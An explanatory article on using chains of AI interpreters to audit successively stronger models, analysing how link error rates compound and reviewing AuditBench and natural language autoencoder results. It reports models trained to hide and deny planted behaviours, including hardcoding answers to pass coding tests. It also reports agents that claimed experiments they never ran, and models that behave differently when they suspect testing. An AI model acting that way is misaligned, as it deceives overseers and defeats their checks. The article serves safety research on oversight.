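# Error compounding in chains of AI interpreters

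## How a chain of AI interpreters would work

A chain of AI interpreters is a proposed way to understand AI systems too large and complicated for people to analyze on their own. People first check an AI system of modest ability that examines other AI systems and explains what goes on inside them. Once they trust it, they use it to help check a stronger interpreter, which then helps them check the next, and so on up to the system whose safety matters. Nobody has yet run such a chain. The main worry is that an overlooked problem or a wrong explanation at any step could let a system pass by mistake, and that system would then help with the next check.

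### What interpretability tries to do

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The resulting procedure is not in a form that a person can follow. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) likens interpreting a model to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code, a common comparison that it takes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

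The practical purpose of interpreting a model's internals is to find what behavioural tests cannot reveal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. A model that behaves well because it is trustworthy may produce the same transcript as one that behaves well because it suspects a test, so telling them apart requires examining their internals.

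Inside a model, researchers mostly find activations. These are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They carry the intermediate results of the computation and change with every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader. Researchers look for single entries in the lists (neurons), or combinations of entries, that stand for something recognisable. They then test their guess about what a component represents, for instance by ablation, which means switching the component off and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

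This is slow work for people, and a large model has far more components than a research team can examine by hand, so researchers have turned to AI interpreters. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported that a cheap set of open eight-billion-parameter models could write descriptions of neurons at or slightly above human quality. Other systems take in activations directly and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

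Some researchers think neural networks are easier to interpret than most of the field believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that a network's own neurons are mostly legible, and that researchers had misread the evidence for hopelessly tangled networks. But Cammarata also wants experiments "at agentic scale" to test the explanations, which means AI agents would do much of the work. If Cammarata is right, an AI interpreter has an easier job and presumably makes fewer mistakes, but people would still need a reason to trust it.

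### Three generations, step by step

The *target* is the model whose inner workings people want to understand. An *interpreter* is an AI system that examines a target and describes in words what the target's mechanisms do. In a chain, the same model serves as both, one after the other. For example, a chain might have three models, A, B and C, each somewhat more capable than the one before.

1. People verify A. It is small enough, or familiar enough, that they can do this without relying on another AI system. They might use *planted behaviours*, hidden behaviours that researchers train into a test model on purpose, and score A's findings against the known answer. They can also study A's own internals.
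2. A helps to verify B. People cannot read B unaided, so A examines B's activations, proposes explanations, runs experiments and writes a report. On the strength of that report people pass B or reject it.
3. B helps to verify C. People again receive a report in words. Their grounds for believing it now include B's reliability, for which their evidence came largely from A.

A *link* is one check, in which a trusted interpreter examines a newer model and either passes or rejects it. A model's *generation* is its position in the chain. People check the first model themselves, so a chain of three generations has two links.

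A has to establish that B can find what is there in C and that B will report what it finds. A *flawed model* is one with a defect that would make it an untrustworthy interpreter of the next generation. B might conceal things deliberately, but it might also be unable to recognise a certain kind of mechanism, or have learned in training to give the answers people hope for. Planted behaviours can be used to test how well B performs on problems whose answers people already know. These tests are weaker evidence of how B will report on C, because people do not have the answers there and B may be able to tell the difference. This is why A looks inside B as well as grading its work.

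People can still check later generations through a *human audit*, which does not rely on the interpreter being examined. But if people could audit C thoroughly by themselves, they would not need A and B.

### Missed mechanisms and false explanations

An interpreter can leave something out or get something wrong. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford, has good examples of both. It proposes a system in which a domain expert, such as a doctor, questions an AI model about its decisions. One AI component, the investigator, reads the model's activations and answers in plain language. Another, the agent, turns the expert's requests into technical operations and chooses the tools.

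Suppose a medical model lets a patient's hair colour influence its advice on surgery. The doctor asks which factors the model considered, and the interpreter lists heart condition and age. The model did consider both, so the doctor has no reason to object to the report, but it omits hair colour. This is a *missed mechanism*, something in the target that matters for the verdict but that the interpreter does not report. In Barez's own version of the example, the investigator does list hair colour, and the doctor asks for its removal. Barez explains that omissions would arise because the investigator learns from examples with known answers. People can rely on it for the kinds of property those examples contain, but should expect it to miss other kinds.

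The other error is a *false explanation*, a report of a mechanism that the target does not have or that works differently than reported. Suppose a neuron becomes active when the model reads that a patient is 72, and the interpreter reports that the neuron detects age. The neuron may instead respond to all sorts of risk factors, or to any number above fifty.

False explanations can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the neuron tracks medical risk and the interpreter calls it an age detector, the model appears to have a bias it does not have. Barez points out that a correction based on this mistake would remove legitimate risk assessment along with the supposed bias. If instead the neuron tracks age and the interpreter calls it a risk detector, the doctor accepts a prejudice as sound medicine. In a chain, false reassurance lets a flawed model become the next interpreter. A false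 alarm stops a sound model, which wastes time and money and may lead developers to retrain it to fix a fault it never had. Missing a mechanism usually makes a model look safer than it is, but an interpreter might instead find a dangerous tendency and overlook the safeguard that keeps it in check.

The reliability of the whole chain depends on the *link error rate*, ε, which is the probability that a model which passed a link is flawed, given that all earlier links were sound. This differs from the share of flaws that an interpreter misses, because ε also depends on how many candidates are flawed to begin with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one candidate in ten is flawed, and that the interpreter catches 80% of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 sound models and 20 flawed ones pass, so ε is 20/920, or about 2%. If half the candidates were flawed,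 the same interpreter would pass 500 sound models and 100 flawed ones, and ε would be about 17%. A detection rate from a test with planted behaviours is therefore not enough to calculate ε. The calculation also requires an estimate of how often developers produce flawed models, and nobody has a good figure for that.

Interpreters' mistakes are hard to catch because there is usually no known correct answer to check against. Barez observes that researchers now judge an interpretation by whether it seems reasonable, by consistency checks and by a limited number of ablations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also acknowledges that nobody can directly check an explanation of an activation, since nobody knows what thoughts the activation encodes.

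The plausibility of an explanation is poor evidence that it is true. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found with the standard analysis of the time that parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The false result came from running a great many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem. Several of the field's main methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have not yet learned anything. These methods include probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property off the activations, and even some causal analyses, which have a better reputation. How often the same methods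 mislead on trained models is a separate question.

AI systems doing the research may also report experiments they never ran. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they had not. The speaker concludes that automating interpretability will not get far without automating its evaluation, and that the tools for evaluating the automated evaluators do not exist yet, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a chain. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful about automated interpretability, but its case also depends on being able to verify progress automatically.

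### Errors within one investigation

Errors can build up within a single link as well as across generations, since investigating even one model takes many steps. In Barez's design, the system forms a hypothesis about the target, locates the components responsible, tests the hypothesis, explains the result to the expert, makes a correction and verifies that it worked. If the system settles on "age" when the right answer is "risk factors", it gives the doctor a wrong explanation and then damages the model while trying to fix it. Barez says the quality of every later step depends on the right hypotheses, and warns that permanent changes to a model can compound.

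All of this concerns one target and ends in one verdict. The chain receives only a pass or a rejection for B, and ε already includes the effect of any small mistakes that went into that verdict. Adding those mistakes up again across the chain would count them twice.

Errors across generations do a different kind of damage, because a wrong verdict on B means that a flawed model examines C. *Inheritance* is the passing of a flaw from one generation to the next because the flawed model does the checking. These errors are also less likely to be noticed. Within one investigation, a later step can expose an earlier mistake. For example, if a correction fails to change the target's behaviour, Barez has the system go back and search for components it overlooked. A wrong verdict on B produces no comparable signal, and B's report on C may look normal.

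### Where the idea comes from

The idea of climbing by small steps goes back to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They wanted to train a model on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. In their method, a human expert, H, works with several copies of the current model, X. H breaks a hard question into subquestions, the copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). X then learns to predict the team's answers directly. As X improves, so does the team, which stays "modestly smarter" than X alone and so gives X better answers to learn from as the cycle repeats.

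People might want the same for verification because it seems hopeless for a person to judge a vastly more capable system in one step, while having a trusted system judge one only slightly stronger than itself seems manageable. If that works once, perhaps it works ten times in a row. Joshua Clymer's proposal for handing safety work to AI successors has a similar appeal.

The 2018 experiments offer only limited support. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. But they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human, and they say the results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in this way. They could also score the final model against right answers, which are normally not available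 for a report on a network's mechanisms.

Another difference is that in iterated amplification the overseer is stronger than the model it trains, whereas in a chain of interpreters A is weaker than B. To make A the stronger overseer, people would have to give it some advantages: many copies working together, more time, human guidance, and direct access to B's activations, without giving B the same access to A's. These might be enough. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a November 2026 forum post by tsogt, asserts that weaker models can interpret larger ones. That is one advocate's opinion, and it remains a conjecture for a whole chain.

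### What exists in late 2026

Single links of such a chain are already in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, AI systems that turn activations into text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. They also gave the tool to an AI auditing agent, which used it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The explanations were useful even though some contained verifiably false claims, and in the case studies the researchers backed up their conclusions with independent methods. The system that puts the activations into words starts out as a copy of the target, whereas the chain described above would use a separate, weaker model that people already trust.

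No one has tested a chain of several generations. The only evidence about how one would behave is therefore mathematical results that hold under stated assumptions and measurements on single links. Anything beyond that is conjecture, including any claim that a measured error rate would stay the same from one generation to the next.

Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the groups best placed to build such a chain, has moved away from its long-standing main aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) announced the change on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reading their outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems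 than it used to. Lindsey names Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Complete accounts have also proved hard to get, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made good progress and now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

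Smith and colleagues reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could attack directly. The uncertainty extends beyond interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly.

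The retreat from complete accounts matters a good deal for a chain, because a partial account of B can miss a mechanism that a complete and correct one would include. Anyone who approves B based on a partial account therefore needs a separate reason to think that the unexplained part is harmless.

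## The argument that small errors multiply

The main objection to a long chain of interpreters rests on three premises.

1. Every link has some error rate. However good the trusted interpreter is, a model that passes may still be flawed, so ε is greater than zero.
2. No later link removes a flaw that has passed an earlier one.
3. The error rate does not fall along the chain. At every link it stays at or above some fixed level.

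If all three hold, the chance that every model in the chain is sound shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer.

This argument would count against some proposed plans. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one in which developers build AI agents that can do safety research, confirm that the agents are not pursuing hidden goals, and then use them to build the safety case for each new generation. In Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), which is partly a dialogue, ten simulated copies of a researcher, who have each had three months, check a copy who has had six. The sceptic objects, "Surely the errors compound." The reply is that they might if no one were watching for that, which amounts to denying premise 2.

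In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay about AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculates how small alignment errors compound. An alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate falls to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and to just over 60% after 500. Clark thinks things can go wrong quickly unless a technique is fully accurate and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to stay accurate on smarter systems. The same arithmetic applies to ε, although Clark is writing about methods for making models behave well and ε describes the models that remain after a check.

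### From one link to a whole chain

Take 1,000 chains, each starting from an interpreter that really is sound, and suppose that ε is 1% at every link. Whenever a candidate fails, developers replace it with a new one. After the first link, 990 of the chains have a sound second model. The next link spoils 1% of those 990, which leaves about 980, and so on. If the error rates at the successive links are ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to εₙ, then

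P(every link sound) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ)

If every link has the same error rate ε, the chance that all n links are correct becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one has failed is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If people may have been wrong about the first interpreter, their own error rate adds one more factor to the product.

Textbook versions usually assume that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one link does not change the chance of a failure at another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the formula from this assumption for a chain of language-model agents under attack, but notes that models of the same family often share biases, which breaks the assumption. The formula for a chain of interpreters does not need independence, because ε₂ is defined as the error rate among chains whose first link was sound. Multiplying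 by 1 − ε₂ is therefore correct however errors at the two links are related.

The connection does matter to anyone filling in the numbers. Suppose that half of all interpretability methods never pass a flawed model and the other half do so at 10% of links. A researcher who cannot tell the methods apart measures an average of 5%, puts it into the formula, and concludes that a ten-link chain fails 40% of the time. But a developer who uses one method throughout has either no chance of failure or a 65% chance, which averages out at 33%. The errors bunch together in the same chains, so fewer chains contain one. (Bunching does much more harm when several interpreters check the same model.)

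If the links in a chain fail independently, their chances of success multiply, so "errors multiply" is a loose description. Multiplying two error rates of 1% gives 0.01%, which is the chance that both links fail, but the chain fails if either link does. The chances of failure roughly add while they are small, so a chain of two links with 1% error rates fails 1.99% of the time.

The sum of the rates is also an upper bound. Any chain that fails has one link where it failed first. The chance that this was the fifth link, say, is at most ε₅, because the chain had to get through four links soundly before it could fail there. Adding up over all the links gives

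P(at least one link fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

This is an instance of the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It also holds if each rate is the overall frequency of failure at that link, regardless of how failures at different links are related.

| ε at every link | 10 links: chance of failure | 10 links: sum of rates | 50 links: chance of failure | 50 links: sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
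| 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 50% | 92.3% | 250% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 500% |

The sum is close to the true figure in the upper rows and useless once it reaches 100%. It gives a rule for planning: to keep the total risk over ten links below 10%, ε has to be about 1%, and to keep it below 1%, ε has to be about 0.1%. At 1% per link, a chain is more likely than not to have failed after 69 links, and at 5% per link, after 14. The chance that a chain has no failure approaches zero only as the chain grows without limit, and nobody is proposing to build endless chains. The total risk for a chain of ten depends heavily on whether ε is nearer 0.1% or 5%.

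A constant ε is a simplification, and evidence from long tasks suggests using it with care. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on such tasks, calls independent errors at a steady rate "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In the studies it reviews, failures cluster at particular stages, and runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that once a model's reasoning passes a critical depth, its accuracy falls faster than the exponential decline that a constant error rate would produce. The measured critical depths range from 19 to 31 across twelve model architectures. Both works study successive steps by AI systems on a task, whereas a chain of interpreters introduces a new model at each generation, so their numbers do not carry over. The product formula still holds because it allows a different ε at each link,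 but raising one measured rate to the tenth power remains conjecture.

### What premises 2 and 3 add

The product gives the chance that no link has ever failed. A failed link leads to a flawed final model only under premise 2, that no later link removes the flaw. Suppose B's only flaw is that it approves every model it checks. C may still be sound because developers may have built it well, in which case the chain has recovered from the failure. If B instead recognises and protects models that share its defect, recovery is much less likely. The calculation is the same in both cases, so whether flaws really pass down in this way needs separate evidence.

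Premise 3 drives the product to zero, and it is a stronger assumption than it may look. If ε starts at 1% and halves at every link, the rates add up to less than 2% however long the chain is, so the total risk also stays below 2%. If the rates instead fall more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third of 1% and so on, their sum grows without limit and the chance of a sound chain eventually goes to zero. Even then, the chance of failure after 1,000 links is only about 7%. A developer who wants ten good links therefore does not need the rates to fall fast enough to keep the sum finite.

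The rate might fall by itself. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, examined a related idea, that an aligned AI system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy their misalignment was to detect. Selection removed the agents that drifted quickly, so drift slowed down. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. When the starting population had fewer agents that hardly drifted, misalignment had more time to build up and become undetectable before the slowdown.

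That is a toy model of agents under repeated selection and includes no interpreters, so it cannot show that ε would fall in a real chain. It does show that the rate need not stay constant, even if the tests never improve. Clymer and colleagues think the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, but they don't rule it out for more powerful ones.

### Why ε is not the miss rate

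The ε in the table above depends on the interpreter's miss rate (the share of flawed candidates it fails to catch), the share of candidates that are flawed to begin with, and the share of sound candidates it wrongly rejects, so the miss rate can't be used as ε directly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and that the interpreter misses 20% of the flawed ones and rejects 5% of the 900 sound ones. Then 20 flawed candidates and 855 sound ones pass. Since 20 of the 875 candidates that pass are flawed, ε is about 2.3%, and the chance of failure over ten links is about 21%.

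Writing *b* for the share of candidates that are flawed, *m* for the miss rate and *r* for the rate of wrongful rejection, the general rule is

ε = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*))

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to read as odds. The odds that a candidate is flawed start at *b* to 1 − *b*, and a pass multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *r*). In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a pass cuts them to a little over a fifth of their starting value.

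| Candidates flawed | Flaws missed | Sound models rejected | ε | Ten links: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 4.3% | 35% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 17.4% | 85% |

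Halving the miss rate does about as much good as halving the share of flawed candidates. Wrongful rejections hardly matter to ε unless there are a great many of them, although they cost money. (They push ε up slightly, since fewer sound models are left to dilute the flawed ones that get through.)

In practice the share of flawed candidates matters most, because the 10% is an assumption that nobody has measured. Researchers can estimate a miss rate, though the results vary widely between tests. In the last two rows of the table, the interpreter stays the same, and raising the share of flawed candidates from 1% to 50% takes the chain from fairly safe to nearly hopeless.

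MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) starts from a much more pessimistic guess, that 90% of the models developers train will be misaligned. Its hypothetical test misses 10% of misaligned models, fewer than the interpreter above, and wrongly rejects 10% of aligned ones. Even so, half the models that pass are misaligned. If every link in a chain had that 50% chance of being misaligned, only about one ten-link chain in a thousand would contain no misaligned models.

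The share of flawed candidates may also change along the chain. Newer training methods might produce fewer or more flawed models, and a candidate far more capable than its checker may be harder to judge. Each link has its own three inputs, and a good result at the first link doesn't determine them for later links.

### An error that does no harm to later checks

Suppose B is a general model whose medical advice depends partly on a patient's hair colour, and A fails to detect this. The defect probably doesn't affect how well B reads the activations of C, so A's mistake should not count towards ε.

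A test that counts every mechanism an interpreter overlooks will therefore tend to overstate the chain's chance of failure. In the worked example, if only a quarter of the flawed models that pass have a defect that would affect their checking, ε drops from 2.3% to about 0.6%, and the chance that a ten-link chain fails drops from 21% to under 6%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* handles the same problem in its chains of agents by relaxing the assumption that any single error ruins the result. A chain with no errors still gives the right result, so the formula remains an upper bound on the chance of a wrong one.

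This is reassuring only to the extent that someone can tell in advance which defects are harmless. B might be unable to recognise a kind of mechanism that C lacks, and that inability might become dangerous two generations later. The last model has no successor to check, so for that model "sound" has to mean fit for the job it will do. If a hospital is going to use it, the hair-colour bias is the defect people wanted to find. A chain of excellent checkers could still approve a final system that gives bad advice.

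### A chain that stops at a rejection

With the inputs of the worked example, developers can't escape the argument by abandoning the chain as soon as an interpreter rejects a candidate, because most chains would never finish. A sound interpreter rejects 12.5% of candidates, and more than a third of those rejected are sound. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 209 get through ten links with every model sound.

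The number of chains that finish with a flaw depends on how a flawed interpreter behaves. If it approves candidates as often as a sound one does, about 54 chains finish with a flaw, which is 21% of those that finish and the same share as when developers replaced each rejected model and carried on. If it approves everything, about 109 chains finish with a flaw and the share rises to 34%, because a chain with a lenient checker is more likely to reach the end. Stopping reduces the number of flawed systems that people end up trusting, which would be about 206 in 1,000 with replacement. But it abandons most chains, and it gives people no extra reason to trust one that finishes.

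Few developers would give up after one rejection, and what they do next can change ε a great deal. MacDermott's post compares two responses. Developers can discard the rejected model and train a new one with a different idea, in which case Bayes' rule applies as before, or they can train models to pass the test. If a flawed model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the flaw in place. The post's analogy is a search for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works quite well, but advertising the phrase in advance with a large prize mostly attracts people who have looked it up.

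In the worked example, suppose developers adjusted every rejected candidate until it passed but removed none of the flaws. Then ε would rise to 10%, and a chain of ten links would fail 65% of the time. The interpreter's approval would no longer be evidence that a candidate was free of flaws, even though the interpreter would be no worse than before at examining a model it had not been used to train.

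Discarding a rejected model and training another is expensive, and the new model may be no better. A reader who commented on MacDermott's post expected training ideas to succeed or fail together, so that either many work or almost none do. If so, each rejection suggests that the next candidate will probably be flawed too. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that developers should use some tests in training and hold others in reserve, and that this choice affects how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. By this reasoning, the safest arrangement for a chain is to keep the interpreter's verdict out of training altogether, but developers who have just paid for a rejected model will be tempted to train on the verdict.

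### Where the remedies apply

Re-checks lower the miss rate and better training methods lower the share of flawed candidates, so both reduce ε. Neither is likely to bring it to zero, so premise 1 strictly still holds, but cutting ε to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long for the same total risk. Anthropic described such a strategy on its Alignment Science blog in 2025, with "many largely-independent lines of defense" that include interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. Anthropic expected this to deal with almost all of the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned agents the chance to do severe harm, but it was writing about agents at roughly human-expert level. The benefit also depends on the defences not missing the same flaws.

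Human audits target premise 2, since people may catch a flaw that an interpreter let through. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses a more ambitious hope that the first AI systems people defer to will work on improving their own alignment and wisdom, and that the improvement will continue through later generations. The first systems would then have to be good enough but not perfect. If this worked, flaws would tend to disappear along the chain, and premise 3 might fail too, because later models would be better checkers than earlier ones.

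Developers can also challenge premise 3 directly by putting more effort into each successive link, so that ε falls along the chain. Smaller steps in capability might at least keep ε from rising, but they require more links. Shortening the chain doesn't challenge any of the three premises, but it gives errors fewer chances to occur. A chain of two links that each fail 5% of the time fails about as often as a chain of ten links that each fail 1% of the time.

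## Error rates measured at a single link

The calculations so far have used invented error rates, and no experiment has measured ε directly. Measuring it would take a large set of candidate models, some flawed and some sound, and an interpreter that passes or rejects each one. Researchers have instead measured quantities related to ε. Some hid a behaviour in a model and counted how often an AI investigator found it. Others counted the false statements in an interpreter's explanations, or tested whether the explanations help predict what a model will do.

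### A test with known answers

The most useful figures for a chain come from *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released in February 2026. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained it not to admit to that behaviour. Some of the models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers and presenting the result as a complete solution.

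The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI system judged whether any was right. Every combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it found the behaviour in 58.0% and missed it in 42%. That tool uses a second AI system to write many different openings, has the target continue them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot, and passes the results to the investigator. The next two best tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three looks inside the target. Some tools that read or alter activations helped with some of the models, but none did as well overall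 as these three, which is discouraging for a plan that depends on looking inside.

The scoring was generous, since one right guess in ten was enough, with no penalty for the other nine. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in February, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably find more.

### Why the training method changes the result

To instil each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour. They also discouraged confessions with two methods. The milder one trained the models on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also penalised answers that did.

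These choices strongly affected how often the investigator succeeded. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the harsher training. In that hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

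The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. A likely reason is that these models have read descriptions of their own behaviour and so have the words to describe it, while models trained on conversations have only seen examples of it. Continuing plain text also resembles the way the document-trained models learned the behaviour. These models confessed more readily even after training against confession.

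Another possible explanation is that the easy models show their behaviour more often. AuditBench did not control for this, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) The researchers used seven training methods to make 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four interpretability techniques on them. The models still differed greatly in how readable they were, and the training method that produced the most readable ones varied with the quirk, the technique and the underlying model.

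Szablewski and colleagues often found a model harder to interpret when they worked a quirk into part of its original training than when they added the quirk afterwards. The first method is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. They also trained 96 new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, a procedure called distillation, and this generally made the quirk far harder to find. That is worrying because developers commonly train new models on the outputs of older ones.

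A success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on how they were planted. Training focused on a single behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of the activations, while a flaw from ordinary training may leave no such mark. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a limitation of their own models. Szablewski's models have only about a billion parameters, so their exact numbers shouldn't be applied to the largest systems, but the results give reason to think that 58% is optimistic for flaws that nobody planted.

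### Evidence that the investigator did not use

An investigator can have the right evidence and still miss the hidden behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They developed their tools by checking whether the output contained useful hints about the behaviour, but several tools that did well on this check gave the investigator little or no help.

The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second AI system to write the openings. Another tool let the investigator choose the first words of the target's reply, which can lead a model to produce text it would otherwise avoid. But the investigator often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

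Some tools also lowered the investigator's success rate. One supplied summaries of conversations in which another auditing system had already tested the target. Investigators that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions themselves, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone. The worst tool altered the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The investigator followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

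In other cases the investigators had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on programming problems. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but investigators then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating.

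A link's miss rate can be higher than its tool's, because the investigator may draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence the tool brings up. In an invented example, a tool brings up the relevant evidence for 80% of flaws and the investigator draws the right conclusion from it 70% of the time, so the link catches only 56% of the flaws. Better investigators may narrow the gap between the two rates without any advance in interpretability.

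### False alarms

AuditBench instructed its investigator to identify the planted behaviour in each model, and all 56 models had one. The investigator would also have submitted ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, so a developer who rejected models whenever it reported one would reject every model.

People could instead follow up the guesses and reject a model only if one of them seems to hold up. If each false guess has an independent 1% chance of seeming to hold up, ten false guesses per model would lead people to reject about 10% of sound models. The real chance is unknown, and the false confessions suggest it may not be small. Clean models to test this on are also hard to find. Llama had oddities of its own before anyone planted anything, so an investigator could report a real problem and have it scored as a wrong guess.

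The closest figure to a false-alarm rate is measured per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. As a control, they ran the same check on 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

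Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured a different check. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clerical tasks that it could not complete because some of the information was missing. They kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it, and tested whether explanations of its activations revealed this. The check wrongly flagged about 1% of transcripts without a made-up answer.

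Neither figure is the chance that an audit of a whole model will wrongly reject it. An audit covers many transcripts and may include checks for many different problems, so there are far more opportunities for something in a sound model to look suspicious.

### How activations become text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together, as follows.

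1. They run text through the target and take an activation, *h*, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model. They scale it to a standard length.
2. The verbalizer, which started as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one of the words. It writes an explanation, *z*, in ordinary language.
3. The reconstructor, which started as a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads only *z*. From that it produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
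4. The error is the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to make this smaller. It also rewards the verbalizer for explanations that led to a small error, so that it writes more like them.

The two models need initial training because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize short texts. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output from drifting too far from readable English.

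Unlike the investigator in the medical example, a natural language autoencoder needs no labelled examples of what an activation means, so it can describe things nobody thought to ask about.

The score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructor) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

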